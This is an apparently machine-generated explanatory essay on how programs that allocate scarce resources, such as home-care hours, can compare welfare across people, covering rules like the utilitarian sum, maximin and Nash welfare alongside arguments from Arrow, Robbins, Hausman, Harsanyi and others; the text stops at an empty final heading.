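# How AI systems that allocate resources should compare welfare across people

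## What it means to compare one person's welfare with another's

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgment about how one person's welfare compares with another's, for example that Ana is worse off than Ben, or that an extra hour of help would do more for Chloe than for either of them. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person. Families, doctors and legislatures make such judgments all the time but seldom write them down. The designers of a program that allocates a scarce resource must either put the comparisons into the code or choose a rule that doesn't need them.

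Programs of this kind already run at large scale. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how engineers have automated a notion of fair shares for internet traffic, cellular base stations and air-traffic slots. They also point out that any fairness index used in automation combines the interests of everyone affected into one measure, and so weighs some people's gains against other people's losses. An engineer who adopts an existing index is therefore comparing people's welfare, possibly without noticing.

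### Twelve hours of care

Suppose a program divides 12 hours of weekly home care among Ana, Ben and Chloe. It compares possible divisions using a utility function for each person, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that person prefers more. For h hours of care, Ana and Ben each have a utility of √h, and Chloe has a utility of 2√h. The square root builds in diminishing returns, so Ana's first hour adds 1 to her utility, but it takes three more hours to add another 1.

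One natural instruction is to maximize the total of the three numbers, which economists call the utilitarian sum. The total is largest when a little more care would add equally to everyone's number. The rate of gain at h hours is 1/(2√h) for Ana and for Ben and 1/√h for Chloe, so the rates are equal when Chloe has four times as many hours as each of the others. The program therefore gives Ana and Ben 2 hours each and Chloe 8, for a total of about 8.5, compared with 8 for an equal split.

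Multiplying Ana's function by 10 changes nothing about Ana. She still prefers more hours to fewer, and she is still indifferent between 3 hours for certain and a coin toss between 12 hours and none, because √3 is half of √12 and multiplying both by 10 preserves that ratio. But this change in notation moves the split with the largest total to about 11.4, 0.1 and 0.5 hours, which cuts Ben's care from two hours a week to seven minutes.

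Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, compares utilities to the numbers on a scale of mass. A person's welfare, like their mass, is not itself a number, and many sets of numbers can represent it equally well. But Kopec and Wang, in *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, stress that one person's utilities do not convert into another's as simply as grams convert into kilograms. Disciplines differ on whether utilities can be compared across people. Kopec and Wang quote computer scientists who write that the existence of a comparable utility scale "is rarely disputed" and an economist who calls such comparisons "scientifically impossible".

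The economist is right about preferences taken alone, as Ana's rescaled function shows. The missing unit would have to come from some further fact about people or from a value judgment, and how hard it is to find depends on what welfare is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, comparisons are hardest to justify if welfare is felt happiness, which each person experiences only from the inside. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, one could assign the same level of welfare to everyone who gets their most preferred outcome, but this would treat a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets what they want. Comparing resources, or what people are able to do, raises fewer moral difficulties of this sort.

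### Levels, units and zero points

Ordinal utility numbers give only the order of outcomes. Cardinal numbers also give the relative size of the differences between outcomes, so they can show that Ana gains more from her first hour than from her second. Squaring Ana's function, from √h to h, preserves the order of her outcomes but not the relative size of the differences, and the new numbers would imply that she prefers the coin toss to the 3 certain hours. Multiplying the original function by 10, or adding a constant to it, preserves both.

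Comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's requires a further claim, about either levels or units. A level comparison is a claim that one person is better off than another, and a unit comparison is a claim that one person gains more from a change than another loses. Suppose for now that the three original functions share a scale and that each person gets 4 hours. Ana and Ben are then at 2 and Chloe is at 4, so on a level comparison Chloe is better off than either of them. If one hour moves from Ana to Chloe, Ana loses 0.27 and Chloe gains 0.47, so on a unit comparison Chloe gains more than Ana loses.

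Comparing units of welfare and comparing levels of welfare can favor opposite allocations. Maximizing the sum relies on units, and it gives Chloe eight hours because the factor of 2 in her welfare function means she gains more from each hour. Maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, relies on levels, and it takes hours away from Chloe because the same factor already puts her ahead. It gives her 1.3 hours and Ana and Ben 5.3 each, which leaves all three at a welfare level of about 2.3.

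Changing the functions shows what each rule relies on. Adding 5 to Ana's function doesn't change the sum's choice of 2, 2 and 8, because every possible total rises by 5. Maximin, however, now gives Ana nothing, because even with no care she appears better off than the others can become. If we instead square all three original functions, maximin chooses the same allocation as before, because the order of who is better off than whom is unchanged, but the sum gives Chloe all 12 hours.

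A prioritarian function gives more weight to a gain when it goes to someone worse off. The standard form raises each person's utility to a power between 0 and 1, for instance by taking its square root, and then adds up the results. Using it requires knowing who is worse off and how much each person gains, but it also requires a meaningful zero that everyone shares. With the original functions, the square-root version gives 3.3, 3.3 and 5.3 hours. Adding 100 to everyone's utility changes no comparison of levels or gains, yet it changes the answer to 2.1, 2.1 and 7.9 hours, almost the split that maximizes the plain sum. The extra priority for the worse off nearly disappears because the differences between people are now small relative to their total utilities.

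Nash welfare is the product of people's utilities, each measured from a zero point such as receiving no care. Multiplying Ana's utility function by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the split with the highest product is still 4, 4 and 4. A split is Pareto efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing, and envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Both properties depend only on each person's own ranking.

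| Rule | Hours for Ana, Ben, Chloe | With Ana's function multiplied by 10 | What it needs in order to relate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 2, 2, 8 | 11.4, 0.1, 0.5 | Units |
| Maximin | 5.3, 5.3, 1.3 | 0.1, 9.5, 2.4 | Levels |
| Prioritarian function (square roots) | 3.3, 3.3, 5.3 | 7.7, 1.7, 2.6 | Levels, units and a shared zero |
| Nash welfare | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | Only each person's own zero point |
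| Pareto efficiency | Any split that uses all 12 hours | The same | Neither levels nor units |
| Envy-freeness | Equal shares | Equal shares | Neither levels nor units |

The rules at the bottom of the table require less, but they have drawbacks. Pareto efficiency permits giving Ana 12 hours and the others none. Envy-freeness in this example permits only equal shares, however much more Chloe might get out of an hour. Nash welfare assumes more than it seems to. It needs a cardinal measure of each person's welfare (squaring only Ana's function gives her 6 hours and the others 3 each), and it treats a given small percentage gain for one person as making up for the same percentage loss to another. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues on similar grounds that comparisons can enter through the way one measures each individual's welfare, without a separate assumption that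 people are comparable.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow examined whether a rule could rank options for a group using only individuals' rankings of them. The rule had to turn any combination of individual rankings into a single consistent group ranking and meet three other conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one person's ranking may always determine the group's. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more options.

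Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with cardinal utilities does not help so long as each person's numbers remain on a private scale. "Cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", he wrote (quoted in Baccelli). Suppose Ana's utility is 2 in one division and 3 in another, and the rule may use only those two numbers. Multiplying her utilities by 298 and then subtracting 594 is a permitted change of scale, and it turns the 2 and the 3 into 2 and 300. A rule that must give the same answer before and after this change cannot use the size of her gain. It can use only the fact that she prefers the second division, which is the information Arrow started from.

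Arrow's impossibility result can be avoided if welfare is comparable between people. Maximin satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once levels are comparable, and the utilitarian sum does once units are comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even cruder information can be enough. If one knows only who falls below some fixed line, a rule that minimises the number of people below it also satisfies the conditions, given a fixed way of breaking ties. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when levels and differences are both comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. For example, the prioritarian function is unavailable because it also needs a shared zero.

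There are ways to avoid Arrow's impossibility result without first assuming that welfare is comparable across people. One is to fix the zero point of each person's utility scale, so that the scale can change only by multiplication. Ana's utilities of 2 and 3 could then become 20 and 30 but not 2 and 300, because the ratio between them must stay the same. Baccelli notes that product rules can meet Arrow's conditions if all utilities are positive. Nash welfare is one such rule.

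Another approach is to drop the condition that only the two options being compared may matter. Normalisation, which puts everyone's function on one scale by some fixed procedure, often does this. Hall and colleagues give an example in which two people bear costs of 2 and 4 under option x, 4 and 2 under y, and 3 and 3 under z. If each person's costs are divided by the range between that person's highest and lowest, x ties with y. If only the costs of z change, to 1 and 8, x wins. Many theorists accept this dependence on a third option and conclude that social choice is possible without interpersonal comparisons. On a strict reading they are right. Baccelli replies that the comparison was made through the third option, which set the scale that made one person's costs commensurable with the other's. This view seems more useful for someone building an allocator, because somebody may have to defend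 the scale even when it is set by the list of options.

The older theory, which ruled out all comparisons, avoided a difficult philosophical issue but could yield no interesting conclusions about inequality, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen in 1998. Nobody can tell from Ana's and Ben's rankings alone that Ben, with his seven minutes, is worse off than Ana, with her eleven hours.

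### Four questions for a working system

A coherent rule may still be useless to a care agency that can't get the data the rule requires, so the first question about any approach is what data it requires about each person. Maximizing the sum of welfare requires knowing how much each person gains from another hour of care, in a common unit. Maximin requires knowing who is worst off under each possible division of hours, while an equal split requires only the number of people.

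Designers usually do not know people's true utilities, as Hall and colleagues acknowledge, and people may withhold the information to protect their privacy. Designers therefore use a stand-in. In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) consider a grid operator who must tell households with solar panels to cut their output. The operator can measure the power a household generates or exports, but not what a kilowatt is worth to that household, and Matt and colleagues do not assume that it is worth the same to all. How good a stand-in must be depends on the rule. A nurse's assessment might reliably establish that Ana is worse off than Ben, which is the comparison maximin requires, without showing how much an hour would help either of them.

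The third question is whether people gain by misreporting. If the program maximises the sum and accepts Ana's own report of her utility function, she can report 10√h and go from 2 hours to 11.4. Under maximin, she can get 11.9 hours by reporting a tenth of her true utility. Under Nash welfare, exaggerating the scale doesn't change her share, but reporting h in place of √h raises it from 4 hours to 6. The problem is more general, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows for rules that pick a single winner from any set of rankings people might submit. If at least three options can win and no one person dictates the result, somebody will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. Equal shares avoid the problem because they don't depend on reports. Measured stand-ins are harder to falsify than statements, though people may change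 their behaviour once they learn what the program measures.

Finally, can the people affected get an explanation of a decision and contest it? Hall and colleagues note that regulated infrastructure often has to run on objective, transparent and verifiable criteria, and they recommend that designers publish the comparison they assumed along with the rule. In their model statement for the solar case, they justify equal weights on the ground that all the households have identical installations and face the same tariff. A household with a different tariff could read that and object. Ben, who gets 2 hours to Chloe's 8, is owed a similar explanation. The difference comes entirely from the 2 in front of Chloe's square root, and he can contest that number only if someone can tell him where it came from.

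## Where a common scale of welfare could come from

In the economist Lionel Robbins's view, no investigation could have helped Ben find the 2 in Chloe's function. In an essay on economic science, Robbins (1932) criticised an argument for redistribution that most English economists of the time accepted. The argument was that the more of anything people have, the less they value a little more of it. A pound would therefore matter less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving pounds from rich to poor would increase total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the first premise, which describes how one person ranks different uses of money. He rejected the conclusion because it requires comparing the sizes of two people's satisfactions.

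Robbins thought that nothing could settle a dispute about whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two observers disagree about whether someone prefers a loaf of bread to sixpence, they can ask, or watch what the person buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor who says that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. A democrat could call this hateful but could not refute it, and could not prove that people have equal capacities for satisfaction either. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are "essentially normative".

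Robbins did not conclude that governments should stop comparing welfare across people. According to Colander's *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, he wanted economic science to avoid value judgments but thought that applied policy had to include them. He was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction because he thought the assumption was convenient and societies that reject it were unstable. On this view, a care agency may multiply Chloe's square root by 2, but it has to defend the number as a policy, not as a measurement.

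### Hausman's argument

Preferences look like firmer ground than feelings, because people reveal them when they choose. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that they are no help. His target was the theory that welfare consists in the satisfaction of preferences, where a preference counts as satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever the person feels. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply that shares its title with Hausman's article, gives his argument three premises:

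1. The only way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule, which assigns 1 to the top of everyone's utility function and 0 to the bottom.
2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. If a conception of welfare does not permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people, it is untenable.

It follows that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences.

Hausman mostly defended the first premise. If we know only the order of Ana's and Ben's preferences, we can't compare their welfare by counting the options each ranks above their own situation, because there is no correct way to count options. Help on Monday morning and help on Monday afternoon could be one option or two, and once gambles count as options, infinitely many lie above and below anything in the middle. Cardinal utilities don't help if they have no upper or lower limit, because everyone is then infinitely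 far from the top and the bottom. If they do have limits, Hausman thought only one comparison was possible. A person at the bottom of their ranking has no satisfied preferences, so Ana's bottom can be lower than Ben's only if "lower" refers to something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain.

Weintraub thinks the arguments for this premise fail. One weak point is the inference that an outcome satisfies none of a person's wants because she ranks it last. Ana prefers every other outcome to her worst one, but her worst outcome could still contain a good deal that she wants.

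The second premise is easier to accept. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes two people, one depressed and one happy, who each have the option they would choose over every other. The zero-one rule counts them as equally well off. Hausman himself conceded that the rule also has the odd effect of counting people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off than others in the same situation, because the top of their scale is further away.

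Weintraub objects that the third premise, if correct, can also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. Felt happiness would be an obvious example, given Robbins's doubts. But it is hard to give up the premise altogether. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) takes it as given that some comparisons are true. A man who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from it. A theory of welfare that can't allow for such comparisons has a serious problem, whatever one thinks of Hausman's argument.

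### Giving everyone the same range

A designer can adopt the zero-one rule as a practical way of putting people on one scale without accepting Hausman's argument. Sevilla explains how to build the scale from choices between gambles. A person's best outcome gets a utility of 1 and their worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the designer finds the gamble between best and worst that the person considers exactly as good. If that gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best outcome, the utility is 0.7.

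Ana and Chloe both find 3 guaranteed hours exactly as good as a coin toss between 12 hours and none, so 3 hours gets 0.5 for each of them. The 2 in Chloe's function disappears, all three functions become √(h/12), and the sum is largest when each person has 4 hours.

This calculation took its range from the program's options, which run from no care to 12 hours. Hausman's version uses everything a person can conceive of, which can give a very different answer. Suppose Ben cares little about home care but a great deal about other things. The difference between no care and 12 hours might cover 2 percent of the distance between his worst and best conceivable lives, while for Ana and Chloe it might cover 20 percent of theirs. Maximizing the sum on these longer scales gives Ben less than four minutes a week and the others almost 6 hours each. A care agency couldn't collect rankings of whole lives,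 so in practice it would use the shorter range and Ben would get 4 hours.

Suppose instead that Ben cares only mildly about everything, so that any change in his circumstances matters a tenth as much to him as it would to Ana. Neither version of the rule accounts for this, because both stretch his range to the same length as hers. He gets 4 hours, although moving one of them to Ana would help her almost nine times as much as it would hurt him.

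Someone who equates welfare with preference satisfaction can reply that Ben's preferences are no milder than Ana's, since he ranks hours as she does and accepts the same gambles. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the general point that choice behaviour is not enough to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The reply is consistent, but it means the agency must treat a stoic and a desperate patient alike whenever they would make the same choices. A better defence of the rule is that it gives people equal influence over the result. That may be a good reason to use it, but equal influence is a principle of fairness and doesn't tell us who gains more from an hour.

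Giving everyone's scores the same range may not give everyone equal influence. For example, an agency might have to choose one of four group outings. Ana wants the concert and doesn't care about the rest, so her scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Ben would equally enjoy two of the other outings, so his are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their ranges are the same, but Ben's scores distinguish between the outings in four of the six possible pairs, while Ana's do so in only three. Variance normalisation adjusts for this by dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is about 0.43 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. The gap between Ana's best and worst outings becomes about 2.3 and Ben's becomes 2, so the concert has the highest total score. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that, among methods of this kind, variance normalisation most plausibly gives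 everyone "equal say".

Variance normalisation also discourages some exaggeration. A person whose true scores are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 might report 1, 1, 0 and 0 to help their second choice. The gap between their best and worst outings stays at 1 under the zero-one rule but shrinks from 2.7 to 2 under variance normalisation.

It does not remove the incentive to lie. According to the essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, unless a normalisation makes one person a dictator, if it leads to Pareto-efficient outcomes it can be manipulated by lying and affected by options other than the two being compared. For example, adding six outings that neither Ana nor Ben wants raises the ratio of her gap to his from 1.15 to 1.33. The mild version of Ben also gets the same variance as everyone else, just as he got the same range.

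### Money, perception and self-reports

A program could take its unit of welfare from something other than people's rankings, and money is the obvious candidate. Suppose Ana has an income of £10,000 and would pay £10 for another hour of care, while Chloe has an income of £100,000 and would pay £50. The hour is worth five times as much to Chloe in pounds, but twice as much to Ana as a share of income. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects to measuring welfare in pounds because the rich tend to get less welfare from each pound, so a wealthy minority can buy the policy it prefers.

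Some economists hoped to avoid the comparison by approving any change whose winners could compensate its losers and still come out ahead. Greaves and Lederman reply that this amounts to assuming that an extra dollar adds the same welfare to everyone, rich or poor. Analysts can instead weight each person's money. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, discusses a method in which the weights are meant to reflect, among other things, how much a change in income affects different people's wellbeing. This is an improvement, but choosing the weights requires the comparison that money was supposed to provide. If Ana's pounds count for ten times as much as Chloe's because her income is a tenth of Chloe's, the analyst has made Robbins's democratic assumption again, by assuming that the two would get the same welfare from the same income.

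Another proposal, made by Francis Edgeworth in 1881, is to use the smallest difference a person can notice as a common unit. Ana might not notice the difference between 60 and 65 minutes of help, or between 65 and 70, and yet prefer 70 minutes to 60. Standard utility theory assumes that this doesn't happen. When it does, her choices reveal the size of her smallest noticeable step. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) counts one such step as the same amount of utility for everyone, and concludes that data on consumer choices are enough to compare utility across people. An earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), shows that a weak condition on society's preferences then leads to a weighted sum of people's utilities, in which a person with smaller steps gets a larger weight.

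Weber's law, a finding of nineteenth-century psychology, implies that the smallest change a person can notice is roughly a fixed percentage of what is already there. Suppose Ana notices a change in her hours once it reaches 10 percent, and Ben once it reaches 20 percent. Doubling their hours would move Ana up a little over seven noticeable steps and Ben not quite four, so the program would count her gain as nearly twice his.

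These steps are probably not equal amounts of anything that matters. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* questions whether they are equal even within a single sense, such as whether the step from weightlessness to a barely noticeable weight is as large as the next step up. Equality is harder to defend between people. A professional taster can tell apart wines that most drinkers can't, without enjoying wine more than they do. A care program that used this unit would also take hours away from people whose illness has dulled their perception, even though they may need those hours most.

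The most direct method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, say from 0 to 10. But people may use the numbers differently. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally well off, but she calls a decent life a 5 and he calls it a 7. A program that helps whoever is worst off will wrongly pick Ana. If the same improvement adds one point to her answer and two to his, a program that looks for the largest gain will wrongly pick Ben. One could ask both to score the same described life and adjust for the difference, but they may imagine that life differently. Differences in scale use that are unrelated to where people live should largely cancel out in a comparison of two towns, but not in a choice between Ana and Ben.

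Even a shared scale would not settle whether satisfaction is the right thing to measure. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that reported satisfaction depends on whom people compare themselves with and what they have got used to. One might judge a slave to have lower welfare than a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire, even if the slave feels happier. Sevilla is more optimistic about measuring attitudes, and thinks researchers could compare them between people by finding the corresponding brain states. He leaves open whether any single attitude sums up how well a person's life is going.

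### Preferring to be someone else

The most ambitious attempt to derive comparisons from preferences relies on what people would prefer if they could be each other. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. We can't tell from these preferences whether Makena with her meat is better off than Laurence with his fish. But Makena may also have an extended preference, which is a preference between being one person in one situation and another person in another. She might prefer being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish to being herself eating meat. Such a preference has the form of a level comparison, and preferences over gambles between such lives would also supply units.

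The difficulty is that someone else may prefer the opposite. John Harsanyi, Serge-Christophe Kolm and others argued that this can't happen once the descriptions are complete. If two people's preferences differ, something about them causes the difference, such as their education or temperament. If the description of each life included that cause, they argued, people would have nothing left to disagree about.

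Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on their age, t, and this function represents them:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

With 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and logarithms to base 10, U rises from 1.25 at age 25 to 1.5 at age 50. Dividing U by t/100 gives another function that represents exactly the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age, but its value falls from 5 at age 25 to 3 at age 50. Neither function shows whether it is better to be older, because age explains the person's preferences here but the person has expressed no preference about age.

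The argument for universal extended preferences contains the same mistake, applied to whole lives. Broome would rather be an academic than a financial adviser because he values the chance to add to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't value it if he were an adviser, but he values it now, and adding the adviser's values to the description of her life doesn't change his own. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference and doubts that either of them is irrational or misinformed.

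Another argument for agreement is that if Broome took on every characteristic of the adviser, nothing of his own personality would remain, so how good that life would be can't depend on who is imagining it. Broome accepts this, but it undermines the role of preferences. His preferring one life to another can hardly be what makes the first person better off than the second. At best, his preference is evidence about something else, which would be the basis of the comparison. Broome has no doubt that people can compare welfare, and he concludes in *Extended preferences* (1998) that the fault lies with the view that all information about welfare comes from preferences.

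Greaves and Lederman also reject extended preferences as a foundation, although they think the idea makes sense. They argue that any version will override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons undecided, or make the link between preference and welfare implausibly circular and holistic. If people's extended preferences differ, someone also has to combine them, and Arrow's theorem is again an obstacle. Their companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommends rules that let third options affect the comparison of two lives, as the zero-one rule and variance normalisation do.

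### A unit that works for everyone

Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people can both measure to find out how their units of utility are related. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define what such a thing would have to be. They call it a virtual commodity. It is a rule, φ, that turns any situation x into a situation φₜ(x) containing t more units of the commodity. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding 2 units and then 3 must be the same as adding 5. The commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

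u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every situation and every feasible amount. A group's utilities are comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. For smooth functions, and under a mild regularity condition, this comes down to a test. In every situation there must be some small change that would raise everyone's number at the same rate.

Their opening example has two ordinary goods. Each person's utility is the amount of the first good they have plus some function of the second, and this function can vary between people. Economists call such utilities quasilinear. Giving anyone t more units of the first good raises their utility by t, so the first good is a common unit of utility.

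We can use this to find where Chloe's 2 could come from. If care is the only good, √h and 2√h have no common unit, because any increase in hours that adds 1 to the first adds 2 to the second. But suppose people also hold credits, m, that they can spend on other things, and that Ana's and Ben's utilities are √h + m while Chloe's is 2√h + m. One credit then adds 1 to everyone's utility, so all three share a unit. The 2 now means that Chloe would give up two credits for her first hour of care, while Ana or Ben would give up one. Ben can check this against her choices. If we multiply Ana's whole function by 10, she and Ben no longer share a unit, even though their preferences are still the same. Caradonna and Raines prove that two functions for the same preferences share a unit only if they differ by an added constant.

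Ben could still object that a credit might matter more to him than to Chloe. The theory does not address this objection. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that comparable utilities match what people feel, only that a planner can consistently treat those utilities as sharing one unit.

The result also depends on whether the virtual commodity changes one person's bundle or a whole division of hours. In the credits example it changes one person's bundle, by the same rule for everyone, but the definition allows both. If each person cares only about their own hours and the total can grow, one rule for changing whole divisions gives each person whatever extra time raises their number by 1. Every scale then passes, including Ana's multiplied by 10. If the total is fixed at 12 hours, no scale passes, because no change makes everyone better off. The test can therefore expose an inconsistent scale,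 but a designer who wants a particular scale may be able to describe the problem in a way that lets it pass.

Caradonna and Raines then ask how a planner should use comparable utilities. A planner who compares only units of utility across people, treats people alike and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must add up everyone's utilities. But the same preferences can often be measured in several units, and each unit gives a different sum. Their main example is gambles over amounts of money, where everyone prefers more money to less.

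| One unit of the virtual commodity | What adding up the utilities amounts to |
|---|---|
| A fixed shift of probability between prizes, in a direction everyone likes | A weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorems |
| A fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best | Relative utilitarianism, the sum after zero-one normalisation |
| The same percentage increase in the probability of every prize except the worst | Nash welfare |

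For a sufficiently varied population, these rules and mixtures of them are the only possibilities. Nash welfare amounts to a sum here, because adding the logarithms of people's utilities ranks outcomes in the same way as multiplying the utilities. This is surprising, since Nash welfare is usually presented as a rule that avoids comparing people.

The choice of unit can decide who gets treated. Suppose a clinic can raise either Ana's chance of recovery from 10 to 20 percent or Ben's from 50 to 65 percent, and recovery is the best outcome for each of them. Relative utilitarianism counts percentage points, so it favors Ben, who would gain 15 to Ana's 10. Nash welfare counts proportional increases, so it favors Ana, whose chance would double while Ben's would rise by less than a third. Their preferences don't show which unit is right, and Caradonna and Raines say the planner needs further economic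 or normative considerations to choose.

Other matters also require moral choices. A common unit doesn't make welfare levels comparable, so it isn't enough on its own for maximin or a prioritarian function. Some groups have preferences too different for any common unit to exist. Even measures in the same currency can fail the test, as Caradonna and Raines show for money metrics. A later section discusses this under equivalent income.

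### Ranking the clear cases

None of these methods gives an exact and uncontroversial exchange rate between Ana's welfare and Chloe's, but many decisions don't need one. Pivato cites Amartya Sen's question of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without knowing exactly how Nero's gain compares with each Roman's loss.

Sen turned this into a method, often called partial comparability. The planner considers many possible sets of weights instead of one, and ranks one outcome above another only if its weighted total is higher under every set in the range. This ranking is incomplete, but it settles many cases that Pareto efficiency leaves open.

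Suppose the agency is confident that Chloe benefits between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much as Ana or Ben from the same hours, and it treats Ana and Ben alike. The best split gives Chloe 6.4 hours if the true figure is 1.5 and 9.1 hours if it is 2.5. For every figure in the range, giving her less than 6.4 hours produces less total welfare than giving her 6.4, and giving her more than 9.1 produces less than giving her 9.1. The agency can therefore reject both dividing the hours equally and giving them all to Chloe.

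Robbins would ask where 1.5 and 2.5 came from. They are still judgments, though easier to defend than exactly 2. Pivato argues that people have some ability to make comparisons of this kind, because they make them across their own lives. Someone who says that they enjoy playing the piano more now than they did as a teenager is comparing two minds with different tastes, and so is someone who decides whether to start therapy. This is good evidence that people can compare similar minds. It is weaker evidence that they can compare strangers, because they have no memories of a stranger's experiences to draw on.

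Pivato's own model ranks combinations of a person's psychology and circumstances without needing numerical weights, and it leaves some pairs unranked. Its first axiom is that comparisons within one psychology must follow that person's own preferences. Its second is that for any person in any situation, there must be some situation that would be at least as good for someone else, and some situation that would be at least as bad. The clear cases are often extreme. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of welfare. If their circumstances are similar, the model can leave them unranked.

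He interprets this in two ways. There may be a true answer that nobody knows, or there may be no answer. If Chloe's exact figure is unknown, a better assessment of her needs could narrow the range of 6.4 to 9.1 hours. If there is no exact figure, no assessment will reduce the range to a single number, and the agency needs some other reason to choose within it. It might choose 6.4 hours, for example, because that gives the most equal split that the comparisons allow.

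## Adding up utilities

For a group of n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the utilitarian sum is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

In the care example, W is largest when Ana and Ben get 2 hours each and Chloe gets 8, where a little more care would add equally to everyone's utility. If a person's utility from h hours of care is k√h, where k is 1 for Ana and Ben and 2 for Chloe, a little more care raises it at the rate k/(2√h), which is about 0.35 per hour for all three at this split.

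The rates are equal when √h is proportional to k, which makes hours proportional to k². The squares of 1, 1 and 2 are 1, 1 and 4, so the hours are split 2, 2 and 8. Squaring makes the split sensitive to mistakes in k. If the agency put Chloe's factor at 3 rather than 2, she would get 9.8 hours instead of 8.

The economist John Harsanyi, who gave the best-known modern defence of adding up utilities, thought people make the comparisons this requires all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This is a unit comparison, so the ticket holder doesn't need to know which friend is happier overall. Harsanyi accepted that such judgments are often wrong, especially between people from different cultures, but he did not think this made them meaningless.

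Being able to compare people's gains doesn't show that a society should add them up. A society could instead give extra weight to the worst off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for other parts of their theory but took the adding for granted. In the 1950s Harsanyi offered two arguments for adding, both based on how people choose between gambles.

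### The impartial observer

Both arguments use expected utility theory. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One of the axioms, independence, requires that if Ana prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both come with the same added chance of some third gamble.

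Harsanyi's first argument imagines an observer who must choose between divisions of care without knowing which of the recipients they will be. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its premises, which are roughly these:

1. One outcome is better for society than another if the observer would prefer it, given an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes.
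2. The observer's preferences, and those of each individual, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
3. If the observer knew they were going to be Ana, they would prefer whatever Ana prefers, and likewise for everyone else.

It follows that society should rank outcomes by people's average utility. The split of 2, 2 and 8 hours gives the observer an expected utility of 2.83, compared with 2.67 for equal shares. When the number of people is fixed, ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the sum.

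The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. He denied that someone who knows nothing about their position should treat every position as equally likely. He thought they should choose by maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls's observer would therefore pick the split of 5.3, 5.3 and 1.3 hours. Impartiality alone doesn't settle this disagreement about how to choose in ignorance.

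The observer's task may also be impossible. Mongin and Pivato point out that a person can imagine having some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's characteristics, but presumably not all of them. And if the observer sets aside all their own preferences, it is unclear who is making the judgment.

The difficulty for a program that needs a common scale is that the observer must already have one, in the form of a view on whether it is better to be Ana with 3 hours or Chloe with 2. This view is an extended preference, so it faces Broome's objection that two reasonable people may prefer opposite lives. Mongin and Pivato add that observers can differ in their attitudes to risk. There could then be as many different sums as observers.

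### The aggregation theorem

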